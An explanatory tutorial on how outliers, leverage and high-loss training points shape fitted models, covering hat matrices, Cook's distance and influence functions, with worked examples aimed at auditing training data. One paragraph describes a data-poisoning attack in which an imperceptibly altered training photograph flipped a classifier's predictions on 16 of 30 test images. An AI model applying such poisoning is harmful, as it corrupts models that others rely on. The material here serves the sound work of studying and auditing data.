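# How outliers and high-loss training points influence a fitted model

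## What an auditor of training data wants to know

A fitted model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer has set them so that the formula's predictions match a collection of recorded examples, the training points, as closely as possible. Each training point has inputs (the words of an email, say) and a label, the value that the model should predict from them (spam or not). The simplest fitted model is a straight line through a scatter of dots, while a neural network may have millions of parameters. In both, some training points affect the fit more than others. For example, deleting one dot may leave the line where it was, while deleting another changes its slope. Statisticians have studied this difference, which they call influence, since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers now use the same mathematics to trace a model's behaviour back to its data.

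An auditor of training data searches a training set for points that are wrong, harmful or responsible for something the model does. There are usually many such points. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, list measurement errors, labelling mistakes by people and by programs, shifts in the population that the data describe, and records planted by an attacker. Koh and Liang point out in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) that in many applications nobody can read the whole training set, even where an expert would recognise a wrong label on sight. The auditor therefore needs a score that ranks the records most worth reading first. The right score depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

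### Four questions

An auditor may just want to know which records are wrong. Each training point then gets its own score, independent of any particular prediction, and a good score helps the auditor find many errors per hundred records read.

Sometimes a person has complained about a single decision, and the auditor wants to know which training points explain that prediction. Each score then applies to one training point and one prediction, because the same point can help with one prediction and hurt another. The highest-scoring points need not be wrong, or even look relevant. When Koh and Liang traced a neural network's correct classification of a photograph of a fish back to its training data, some of the most helpful images were of dogs.

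A third auditor notices that a model keeps making the same kind of mistake and wants to know which training points caused it. Koh and Liang created such a case using records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted patients, and the resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set. Influence scores exposed the cause: for a misclassified child picked at random, the 4 children left in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not expose it, since 14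 of the 127 inputs had a larger coefficient than the one that marks a patient as a child.

The problem was which children were missing from the data. The experiment did not make any of those 4 records false, so a search for wrong records would have found nothing.

Finally, the auditor may care less about predictions than about whether a conclusion somebody has drawn from the model rests on a few points. Cook and Weisberg warn in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more accurately than the overall relationships between the variables. The lecture notes *Unusual and Influential Data* give an example in which one data-entry error created an apparent difference between men and women. In 1990, Davis published the measured and self-reported weights of 183 men and women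 who exercised regularly. If a separate line is fitted for each sex to predict reported weight from measured weight, the men's slope is 0.99, so their reports closely track their measured weights. The women's slope is about 0.27, which would suggest that light women overstate their weight and heavy women understate it. The gap between the slopes is about thirteen times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would not raise doubts about it. But somebody had entered one woman's measured weight as 166 kg, and correcting that entry raises the women's slope to 0.93 and reduces the gap to about one and a half standard errors.

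### Residual, loss and leave-one-out retraining

A few definitions are enough to say what went wrong there, and a fitted line is all they require.

The training loss of a point is the fitted model's loss on that example, and a high-loss point is one the model fits badly. Fitting makes the average of these losses as small as possible. In least squares, the usual way to fit a line, the loss is r², where r is the residual, the point's observed value minus its fitted value. On a plot, the residual is the vertical gap between the point and the line. Classifiers also have a loss, although they have no such gap. In logistic regression, the loss grows as the model assigns less probability to the recorded label.

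Neither quantity measures how much the point changed the model. The direct way to measure this is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the point, refitting the model to the remaining n − 1 points, and comparing the two fits' parameters or their loss on a test example. Ranking every training point this way takes n further fits. That is easy for a line, where algebra gives the exact answer without refitting, but infeasible for a large neural network. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that estimating the effect has become the preferred approach. Influence functions provide one such estimate.

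### Leverage

The other quantity the auditor needs is leverage, which measures how far a point's inputs lie from those of the others. It comes out of a convenient fact about least squares: every fitted value is a weighted sum of the observed labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. Collect the weights in a square table, with a row for each fitted value and a column for each label, and the result is the hat matrix. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. The matrix turns the labels y into the fitted values ŷ, and so puts the hat on y. In symbols,

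ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ y,

where X holds the inputs, one row per point, and the hat matrix is everything that stands before y.

A point's leverage, h, is its diagonal entry in this matrix. If the point's label increases by one unit and nothing else changes, the fitted value at that point increases by h. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. When h = 1, the fit passes exactly through the point whatever its label, so one parameter is in effect devoted to that observation. The leverages sum to the number of coefficients, p, so their average over n points is p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch suggest closely examining any point whose leverage is more than twice the average.

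For a straight line the formula is short:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx.

Here x̄ is the mean of the inputs and Sxx is the sum of their squared deviations from that mean. The 1/n term is there because every label contributes to the overall average, and the line must pass through that average. The other term grows with the square of the input's distance from the mean. The formula doesn't include the labels, so the same inputs give the same leverages whatever is being predicted, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) notes.

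Five records with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean input of 4 and an Sxx of 50. The record at x = 4 has leverage 1/5 + 0 = 0.20, and the record at x = 10 has leverage 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. The fitted line will pass close to the record at x = 10 whatever its label is. In Davis's data, the woman with the false weight has a leverage of 0.71, compared with an average of 0.02.

A plot makes unusual points easy to see when there is only one input, but it may not when there are several. Hoaglin and Welsch examine ten wooden beams, with specific gravity and moisture content as inputs and strength as the label. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.60, because its combination of specific gravity and moisture content is unusual, though neither value is extreme on its own.

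### Odd labels, odd inputs, and both

Penn State's *Influential Points* uses "outlier" only for a point whose label is far from the model's prediction, and calls a point with unusual inputs a high-leverage point. A wider definition is more useful to an auditor, since nobody knows in advance which column holds the mistake. Here, an outlier is a point far from the pattern of the rest in its inputs, in its label given its inputs, or in both. These three cases behave very differently, as the five records show. We start with every label equal to its input, so that the points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, and then examine one record at a time, changing its label in two of the three cases.

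| Record (input, label) | What is odd | Leverage | Residual | Training loss | Slope with it | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | label | 0.20 | 4.0 | 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (10, 10) | inputs | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (10, 15) | both | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Both false labels are too high by 5. The error at x = 4 raises the whole line by one unit without changing its slope, and the false record stands out with a loss of 16. The same error at x = 10 raises the slope from 1.0 to 1.6, which brings the line so close to the false record that its loss is only 0.16. The accurate record at x = 4 now has the largest loss, and an auditor who reads in descending order of loss will check two accurate records before reaching the false one.

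"Outlier", "high-loss point" and "influential point" mean different things. Whether a point is an outlier depends on the pattern of the other data. Whether it has high loss depends on a particular fitted model, which the point itself helped to shape. Its influence is the difference between the model fitted with it and the model fitted without it. The record (10, 10) is an outlier in its inputs, but it has zero loss and removing it doesn't change the fitted model.

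Real data show the same pattern. Among the ten beams, beam 6 has the largest residual and so the highest training loss, more than seven times that of beam 4. Yet deleting beam 4 moves each coefficient by roughly 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors, while deleting beam 6 moves them only about a quarter as far. The effect of Davis's false record also depends on which variable the regression predicts. If it instead predicts measured weight from reported weight, the 166 kg becomes an odd label attached to a woman whose reported weight is near the average for women. The error then barely changes the coefficients, but it lowers the share of variance that the model explains from 0.97 to 0.70.

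An auditor also can't rely on scanning each column for extreme values. In an example from Carnegie Mellon University, a line fitted to a set of points has a slope of 1.96. Adding a point whose input and label are each ordinary, but whose combination breaks the pattern, lowers the slope to 1.69. Adding instead a point that is extreme on both axes but lies along the line changes the slope only to 2.00. The scan would flag only the second point, even though the first has more influence on the fit.

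### Where influence scores come from

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, early work on the problem tried to identify the single most likely outlier, which under simple assumptions about the errors was the point with the largest residual. Methods based on derivatives arrived in the 1970s. The jackknife recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn, and Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 replaces the deletion with a vanishingly small change in the observation's weight. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) wanted to judge estimators rather than individual records, and studied what is essentially an estimator's first derivative, which shows how far the estimate moves when a little data at a given value enters the sample. According to *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (Fisher and Kennedy, 2019), influence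 functions began as a description of how stable an estimator is when outliers are present. A common way to find a robust estimator is to look for one whose influence function is bounded.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how far the coefficients move when one deletes a single point. Analysts already had each point's residual and a number that amounts to its leverage, but no obvious way to combine them. Cook's distance combines them into one number. He tried it on yearly employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest residual, after adjustment for its standard error, was 1956, but 1951 had the most influence on the fit, even though it had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage. So many other measures soon followed that Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points,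 and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called their number bewildering and argued that three of them, with some plots, were enough. In the same year, Cook (1986) doubted that Hampel's curve was much help with this sort of diagnosis, though it had been valuable for designing robust estimators.

The examples in this literature were small. One of Cook and Weisberg's, from 1980, had 24 points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to machine learning in 2017. They applied it to a handwritten-digit classifier with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and to neural networks that violate the theory's assumptions. An auditor most needs to understand their observation that, in logistic regression, one factor in the influence formula gives points with high training loss more influence, which reveals that outliers can dominate the model's parameters. Because the formula has other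 factors too, the observation holds for two points that are alike in everything but their loss. The records (4, 9) and (10, 15) also differ in other ways. The first has a hundred times the loss of the second, but only the second changes the slope.

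## Computing a point's influence and seeing where the loss enters

The claim that high-loss points get more influence concerns one term in the influence formula. Deleting a point is a discrete change, so we can't differentiate with respect to it. Instead, we give the point an adjustable weight, calculate how fast the parameters change with that weight, and extrapolate to a weight of zero, which is equivalent to deleting the point.

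### Reweighting one point

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on a training point z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training points. Fitting finds the parameters θ̂ at which R is smallest. Now give one point z some extra weight ε and fit again. The new parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the original fit. Each point has weight 1/n in R, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

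At the bottom of a smooth valley the slope is zero in every direction. The new parameters therefore satisfy

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. The unknown θ̂(ε) sits inside both gradients, so there is usually no way to solve this exactly. But if ε is small, θ̂(ε) is close to θ̂, and a straight-line approximation to each gradient is good enough. Let Δ be the shift θ̂(ε) − θ̂, let g be the loss gradient of z at θ̂, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The condition becomes

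[∇R(θ̂) + ε g] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0.

Here ∇R(θ̂) is zero, because θ̂ was itself a minimum. The product ε ∇²L(z, θ̂) Δ multiplies one small quantity by another, so it vanishes faster than the rest as ε shrinks, and we can drop it. That leaves ε g + H Δ ≈ 0, and hence

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so it moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g. Koh and Liang give this derivation in an appendix but warn that it is not fully rigorous and refer readers to statistics textbooks for the careful version. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* describes the fitted parameters as a balance in which every training point pulls them in the direction that would lower its own loss. At θ̂ these pulls cancel, so removing a point shifts the balance.

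We can check the formula on the five records with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. For a fitted line, it predicts that deleting a point lowers the fitted value there by h × r, the leverage times the residual. The false record (4, 9) has h = 0.20 and r = 4, so the predicted drop is 0.8, but the actual drop is 1.0. The prediction is too small because we dropped the term that accounts for the deleted record's own contribution to H. Deleting the record removes that contribution, so the line moves a little further than the formula predicts. With squared loss, keeping the term gives exactly 1.0.

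The omission causes a large error for the false record (10, 15), which supplies 36 of the 50 units of Sxx and so largely determines the slope. The formula predicts that deleting this record lowers the slope by 0.048, but the actual drop is 0.6.

### What the derivation assumes

Dropping ∇R(θ̂) assumes that training reached a minimum. If training stopped early, some gradient remains. Koh and Liang show that, to a first approximation, the remaining gradient adds the same shift whichever point one reweights, so it doesn't affect comparisons between points.

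The straight-line approximation requires a loss with second derivatives, but the support vector machine is a classifier that uses the hinge loss, which has a kink. The loss is zero for points that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin, and beyond the kink it rises in a straight line. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't show how close a point is to it. Koh and Liang found that the scores considerably overestimated the effect of deletion. They then kept the same fitted model but computed the scores with a slightly rounded hinge, and the predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential points had a correlation of 0.95.

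Inverting H requires R to be strictly convex, which here means that it curves upwards in every direction. Least squares meets this condition when no input is a combination of the others, and logistic regression meets it whenever the fit includes a squared penalty on all the coefficients. Neural networks generally don't meet it, and only retraining can show how much less accurate this makes the scores.

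### From parameters to a test loss

An auditor rarely cares about the parameters for their own sake. By the chain rule, the change in the loss on a test example is roughly the parameter shift multiplied by g_test, the gradient of that example's loss:

change in test loss after deleting z ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g.

A positive result means the model would do worse on the test example without z, so z was helpful, while a negative result means z was harmful. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of adding weight to a point, so its signs are reversed.

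Suppose a test example has input 2 and label 2. With the false record (4, 9) in the training set, the line predicts 3, so the test loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to the prediction is 2. The predicted drop of 0.8 gives a score of 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. Its negative sign is correct, since the record is harmful, but the score overshoots the actual change of −1 because the squared loss flattens as the line approaches the label.

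Most of the computation goes into forming and inverting H. With p parameters, H has p² entries, and the two steps take on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming H explicitly. Multiplying the Hessian of one point's loss by a vector takes about as long as computing one gradient, and iterative methods can find H⁻¹g_test from such products alone. They do this once for each test example, and each training point's score is then the dot product of H⁻¹g_test with g. On their digit classifier, ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one training image per step, gave accurate scores. The total number of steps was smaller than the number of training images.

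### Loss, resistance and alignment

The loss enters through g. Suppose the model has a single output a, such as the height of a line. The parameters affect the loss only by changing a, so the chain rule splits the gradient into a number and a vector, g = s v. The number s is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and the vector v is the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. In a linear model v is simply the point's inputs, with a 1 for the intercept. The influence score becomes

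(1/n) × s × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ v.

The loss factor, s, is the only part of the formula that depends directly on how badly the model fits this training point. H⁻¹v gives the direction and distance the parameters move per unit of s. They move farther in directions where the loss over the training set has less curvature. The product with g_test measures alignment, or how much of the movement affects the test example. If the movement is at right angles to g_test, the score is zero however large the training point's loss. g_test also contains a loss factor for the test example, but this multiplies every training point's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking.

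R has a single curvature along each of the Hessian's principal directions, and H⁻¹ divides the component of v in that direction by that curvature. A component of 1 becomes 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, and 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01. Flat directions offer little resistance because parameters can move a long way along them without much increasing the loss on the other training points.

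Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, trained a neural network to recognise the phases of a quantum system. The gradients of typical points tend to lie along steep directions, where the training data strongly determine the parameters. An outlier's gradient may instead lie along one of the many nearly flat directions, so deleting the outlier can move the parameters far enough to affect a wide range of dissimilar test examples. An outlier can therefore gain influence from an odd label, through s, or from odd inputs, through H⁻¹v.

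When the test example is the training point itself, gᵀH⁻¹g is the point's self-influence. Dividing it by n gives the estimated rise in the point's own loss after deletion. In least squares, this estimate is 2hr², or twice the leverage h times the training loss r², so both routes appear in one expression.

Koh and Liang tested the score without the loss factor or H⁻¹. They fitted a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For one test image of a 7, they plotted each training image's full score against versions with parts missing. Without the loss factor, many training images that should have scored close to zero received high scores. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, but many of the harmful images were 7s, so many scores had the wrong sign. With both parts removed, the score measured little more than how similar two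 images look, and it tracked the full score poorly.

The signs are wrong without H⁻¹ because pixel values are never negative. The dot product of two images therefore can't be negative either, so the sign depends only on the labels. In a made-up example, two pixels usually light up together, so H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. The test image is (1, 0.2) and a training image with the same label is (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.4, which makes the training image look helpful. With H⁻¹ in between, the product is −2.8. Raising or lowering both weights together would add a lot of loss on the other data, but raising one while lowering the other would add little. The training image therefore raises the weight on its own bright pixel and lowers the weight on the other, which is the one the test image depends on.

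In these plots, Koh and Liang used the full influence score as the baseline, not the result of retraining. The plots therefore show that both parts affect the score a great deal, but not that the full score is correct. Koh and Liang chose the test image arbitrarily and report similar trends for others.

### How fast the loss factor grows

For squared loss, L = r², so the loss factor has size 2|r|, or twice the square root of the loss. A residual ten times as large gives a hundred times the loss and, with the same inputs and the same H, ten times the influence. The loss factor has no upper limit, which is why Hammoudeh and Lowd call an outlier's potential influence on a least-squares model unbounded. Other losses slow this growth. With the estimator in *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026), influence grows with the logarithm of the residual,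 but still without limit.

Logistic regression behaves differently. Code the two labels as −1 and 1, and define a point's margin as its label times the model's output. A positive margin means that the model favours the recorded label. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), and the loss factor has size

σ(−margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(margin)) = 1 − exp(−loss).

This is the probability that the model gives to the other label, so it can't exceed 1.

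| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Training loss | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 1.000 |

As the margin falls from 3 to 0, the loss grows about fourteenfold and the loss factor about tenfold. From −3 to −10, the loss more than triples but the factor rises by only 5%, so once the model has clearly misclassified a point, a worse error barely increases the factor. When the loss is small, the factor nearly equals it, so a point with a loss of 0.001 has about a thousandth of the factor of a badly misclassified one. In logistic regression, then, the loss factor mostly separates the points that the model fits well from all the others.

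Koh and Liang exploited the difference in an attack on a classifier of dog and fish photographs. They trained only the top layer of a neural network, which is equivalent to logistic regression. One training photograph showed both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of 77%, so its loss factor was 0.23, while no other training photograph's exceeded 0.10. They changed that photograph too slightly for anyone to see, which flipped the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test photographs.

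Because the loss factor stops at 1, a misclassified point needs unusual inputs to dominate the fit. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (Basu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) gives the gradient of one point as (π − y)x, where y is now 0 or 1 and π is the predicted probability of a 1. Since π − y is bounded, only a large x can make the gradient large, and in logistic regression extreme inputs have little effect unless the label is wrong. For example, in a model with one input and a coefficient of 1, a point at x = 10 has a gradient of size 10 if its label is wrong and 0.00045 if it is right. The second gradient is about 22,000 times smaller because the large input also makes the model almost certain of the right answer.

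Statisticians have reached the same conclusion for more elaborate models. *New robust statistical procedures for polytomous logistic regression models* (2017), which deals with more than two classes, reports that influence under the usual fitting method is unbounded as the inputs grow. *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models* (2023), where each input is a whole curve, reports that misclassified points affect the usual estimators badly, especially when they also have high leverage. Wrong labels can still harm the fit even though the loss factor has a ceiling, because the ceiling applies to one point at a time and a data set may contain many wrong labels. *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) reports that influence stays bounded when only the recorded class changes, but it also describes the usual method's weakness against such errors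 as well known.

A classifier with more than two classes has one output for each class, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the recorded class. The loss factor is now a list of derivatives, one for each output. The entry for the recorded class is p − 1, whose size is again 1 − exp(−loss), and the entry for each other class is that class's probability. The Euclidean length of the list is between 1 − p and 1.41 times that, so it too levels off as the loss grows.

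### Does lower loss always mean a smaller gradient?

In all these cases the loss factor tends to rise with the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that with one output the ordering is perfect, under stated conditions. The loss ℓ(a) must be non-negative, twice differentiable and strictly convex. It must also either decrease throughout, as logistic loss does when the margin grows, or be symmetric about zero, as squared loss is when a is the residual. Then, for any two values a and a′,

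if ℓ(a) < ℓ(a′), then |ℓ′(a)| < |ℓ′(a′)|.

The proof uses strict convexity, which means that the slope ℓ′ increases with a. If the loss is decreasing, a lower loss means a larger a, where the slope is still negative but closer to zero. If the loss is symmetric, the same argument applies to its left half, which is decreasing, and the right half mirrors it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the result generally carries over to many classes. There are exceptions because the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded class, while the length of the vector of derivatives also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. Suppose that, with three classes, one point has a probability of 0.45 on its recorded class and 0.55 on a single wrong one. Another has 0.40 on its recorded class and 0.30 on each of the others. The second point has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but the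 shorter vector of derivatives, 0.73 against 0.78. Such reversals can occur only when the two points have fairly similar probabilities on their recorded classes, because the division of the remaining probability can change the length by a factor of at most 1.41.

A more important limit is that the theorem concerns only s, the derivative with respect to the output. Influence depends on the full gradient g = s v, and v varies with the inputs. In the fit that includes the false record (10, 15), the accurate record (1, 1) has a residual of 0.8 and a loss of 0.64, four times the false record's 0.16. But its gradient has length 2.3, compared with 8.0 for the false record. Gradient length isn't a safe substitute for influence either, because it changes when an input is recorded in different units, while the full score stays the same because H changes to compensate.

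Some researchers want to speed up neural network training by training mostly on the examples with the largest gradients. Loss takes less computation than gradient length, so they have measured how closely the two agree. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compares them on the first 20,000 examples of several training runs. Examples with large gradients always had high loss, but in a language model, some high-loss examples had very small gradients. The suggested explanation is that one of the network's internal functions had reached a flat region, so the output was wrong but barely responded to changes in the parameters.

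Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, therefore reject the loss as a stand-in for gradient length. They bound the gradient's length by a constant times the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the last layer's outputs, before the softmax. They argue that common ways of initialising and normalising a network make its internal signals similar in size across examples, so most of the variation in gradient length comes from this derivative. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) relies on a similar bound. If the argument is right, loss should be a better guide to gradient length in such networks than in a fitted line with one remote input. In an image classifier, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the ratio between the typical gradient lengths of two groups of training images closely followed the groups' losses throughout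 training.

### Correcting a label instead of deleting the record

The loss factor applies to deleting a point. An auditor who finds a wrong label may prefer to correct it, and Koh and Liang extend the derivation to that case by moving the point's weight of 1/n from the original record to the corrected one. If g′ is the gradient with the corrected label, the parameters change by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ (g′ − g).

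In logistic regression, g = (π − y)x, so π cancels when y changes from 0 to 1, and the gradient changes by −x. The predicted effect of correcting a label therefore doesn't depend on the point's own loss. A mislabeled point that the model fits well gets the same score as a poorly fitted one with similar inputs.

The same cancellation happens in least squares, and the estimate is also exact there because H depends only on the inputs, not the labels. For the false record (10, 15), the formula correctly gives a 0.6 drop in slope when the label is corrected to 10, although the same method gives 0.048 for the effect of deletion. The auditor needs a corrected label to try. In a yes-or-no problem, there is only one other label, so a computer can score every record this way, but for a measured quantity such as a weight, somebody must first propose the right value.

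## Measuring how far one outlier moves a fit

For the false record (10, 15), the influence formula predicted less than a tenth of the actual change in slope. An auditor needs to know when the formula will be that inaccurate. Least squares is useful for studying this because it also has an exact formula for the effect of deleting a point. Six points are enough to compare the two formulas: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and an outlier at (10, 0).

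### Six points and one line

The first five points lie exactly on the line y = x, so without the outlier the slope is 1 and every residual is zero. With the outlier, the slope is −0.053 and the intercept is 1.842. The line is now almost flat, and someone who saw only the coefficients would conclude that x and y are barely related.

The outlier outweighs the other five points here because least squares fitting squares each residual. The line y = x misses only the outlier, by 10, for a total loss of 100. The nearly flat line misses all six points, but its total loss is only 13.2.

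| Point | Fitted value | Residual | Training loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.842 | −1.842 | 3.39 | 0.342 |
| (1, 1) | 1.789 | −0.789 | 0.62 | 0.253 |
| (2, 2) | 1.737 | 0.263 | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| (3, 3) | 1.684 | 1.316 | 1.73 | 0.168 |
| (4, 4) | 1.632 | 2.368 | 5.61 | 0.174 |
| (10, 0) | 1.316 | −1.316 | 1.73 | 0.868 |

The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual, −1.316, is smaller in size than those of the good points at x = 0 and x = 4. Its loss is only tied for third largest, with that of (3, 3). A robust refit that only discounted points with large training residuals would discount the good point (4, 4) first.

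Hoaglin and Welsch recommend a closer look at points with more than twice the average leverage. The average here is 0.333, and the outlier's leverage is 0.868, so this rule does flag it. But leverage depends only on the x values, so it would be 0.868 whatever the label at x = 10.

### The exact effect of deleting a point

If the sixth point were (10, 10), it would lie on the line through the other five, and adding it would not change the fit. Leverage is the change in a point's fitted value per unit change in its label, and this point's leverage is 0.868. Lowering its label from 10 to 0 therefore lowers the fitted value at x = 10 by 0.868 × 10 = 8.68, from 10 to 1.32, and leaves a residual of 0 − 1.32 = −1.32.

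The same argument works for any point in any least-squares fit. Let e be the point's label minus the value that the other points alone would predict for it. Put the point on their prediction first, where it has no effect, and then move its label by e. The fitted value moves by he, which leaves a residual of

r = (1 − h) e, or e = r / (1 − h).

The residual of a point with leverage 0.868 is only 13% of its full error. For the outlier, −1.316 / 0.1316 gives the full error of −10 without refitting the line.

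The coefficients follow in the same way. They are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so moving one label by e changes them by (XᵀX)⁻¹x e, where x is that point's row of inputs, with a 1 for the intercept. Deleting the point undoes this change:

exact change on deletion = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ x r / (1 − h).

The influence estimate for squared loss comes from (1/n) H⁻¹g. Here g = −2r x and H = (2/n) XᵀX, so

influence estimate = −(XᵀX)⁻¹ x r.

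The two expressions differ only by the factor 1/(1 − h). The estimate uses the residual as the point's full error, but fitting the point has already reduced that error by a fraction h. Dropping the point's own contribution to H in the earlier derivation caused the same shortfall.

For the slope of a line, the relevant entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹x is (x − x̄)/Sxx. In the example, x̄ is 3.33 and Sxx is 63.3, so the outlier's entry is 0.105. Multiplying this entry by the full error of 10 gives 1.053, which is exactly the rise in slope from −0.053 to 1. Multiplying it by the residual gives an estimated rise of only 0.139, which is too small by a factor of 7.6.

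Cook derives the exact formula from a matrix identity for the inverse of XᵀX after one row is removed. The formula was useful in 1977 because it made the n extra regressions unnecessary. One fit to the full data gives every r and every h, which are enough to calculate the effect of deleting any single point.

### Cook's distance

Deleting a point changes several coefficients at once, and they may be in different units. Cook's distance reduces the changes to one number. With Δ for the exact change in the coefficients, p for their number, and s² for the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p,

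D = Δᵀ XᵀX Δ / (p s²).

The numerator is the sum, over all n points, of the squared changes in their fitted values. Substituting the exact formula for Δ turns it into h e², so

D = h r² / ((1 − h)² p s²).

Cook writes this as D = (t²/p) × h/(1 − h). Here t is the studentised residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error, s√(1 − h), and h/(1 − h) is the ratio of the fitted value's variance to the residual's variance. The first factor measures how unusual the label is given the inputs, and the second measures how much the inputs allow that label to affect the fit.

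| Point | Estimated slope change on deletion | True slope change | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.097 | −0.147 | 0.41 |
| (1, 1) | −0.029 | −0.039 | 0.04 |
| (2, 2) | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| (3, 3) | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| (4, 4) | −0.025 | −0.030 | 0.22 |
| (10, 0) | 0.139 | 1.053 | 13.2 |

The influence estimate ranks the outlier first, but only narrowly. The outlier's estimated effect on the slope is 1.4 times that of (0, 0), while the true ratio is 7. Their Cook's distances differ by a factor of 32. An auditor who plotted the influence estimates would see two points of similar importance, even though (0, 0) is a good point.

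Cook gives D a scale by comparing it with a confidence region, the set of coefficient values that are plausible given the data at a chosen confidence level. Deleting the outlier moves the coefficients to the edge of the 98% region. In an uncomplicated analysis, Cook would like the coefficients to stay well inside the 10% region whichever point is deleted. Here, even deleting (0, 0) moves them to the edge of the 31% region, because a line fitted to six points is poorly determined.

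D also limits how far deleting a point can shift any one prediction. Cook shows that the squared shift, divided by the prediction's estimated variance, is at most pD. Deleting (2, 2) therefore moves the line by at most 0.08 standard errors at any x, so an auditor can skip that record regardless of which predictions matter. For the outlier, the bound is 5.1 standard errors, and deleting it shifts the prediction at x = 10 by exactly that much.

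Points with very different residuals and leverages can have the same Cook's distance. Cook gives four examples, with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. In each case pD is 9, so all four have the same overall effect on the fit. In his example with 3 coefficients and 27 points, deleting any one of them would move the coefficients to the edge of the 95% confidence region. A test on residuals could identify only the last two as having outlying labels. The first two have ordinary residuals, so one has to look at their inputs to see why they matter.

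The yearly employment figures show the same pattern. The studentised residual t is larger for 1956 (1.83) than for 1951 (1.64), but the variance ratio h/(1 − h) is 0.49 for 1956 and 1.60 for 1951, so the distance D is only 0.23 for 1956 and 0.61 for 1951. Cook recommended that regression programs print t, the variance ratio and D side by side. That still seems right for an audit, because the auditor can use D to decide which record to open and the other two for a hint about which column to check.

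### The same error in a different place

Suppose the error of 10 had occurred in the middle of the data instead, so that the sixth point is (2, −8). The other five points predict 2 there, so e is again −10. But the leverage is only 1/6, because x = 2 is the mean of the inputs. The line moves a sixth of the way toward the label, leaving a residual of −8.33. The point's training loss is 69.4, forty times that of the outlier at (10, 0) and twenty-five times that of any other point in the same fit, so sorting by loss would put it first.

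This sixth point has the same error as the earlier one and a larger loss, but it changes the fit much less. The slope stays at exactly 1, because x − x̄ is zero, and the whole line drops by 1.67. The influence estimate is also much more accurate, because the factor 1/(1 − h) is now just 1.2. It predicts that deleting the point raises the line by 1.39. Cook's distance is 0.4, compared with 13.2 for the earlier one.

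The point (10, 10) has the same leverage as (10, 0) but no residual, so both formulas correctly give zero for the effect of deleting it. Such a point is usually useful in practice because, in noisy data, it would make the slope more precise. It raises Sxx from 10 to 63.3, and the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to Sxx. An auditor who deleted records for their leverage alone would discard some of the most informative ones.

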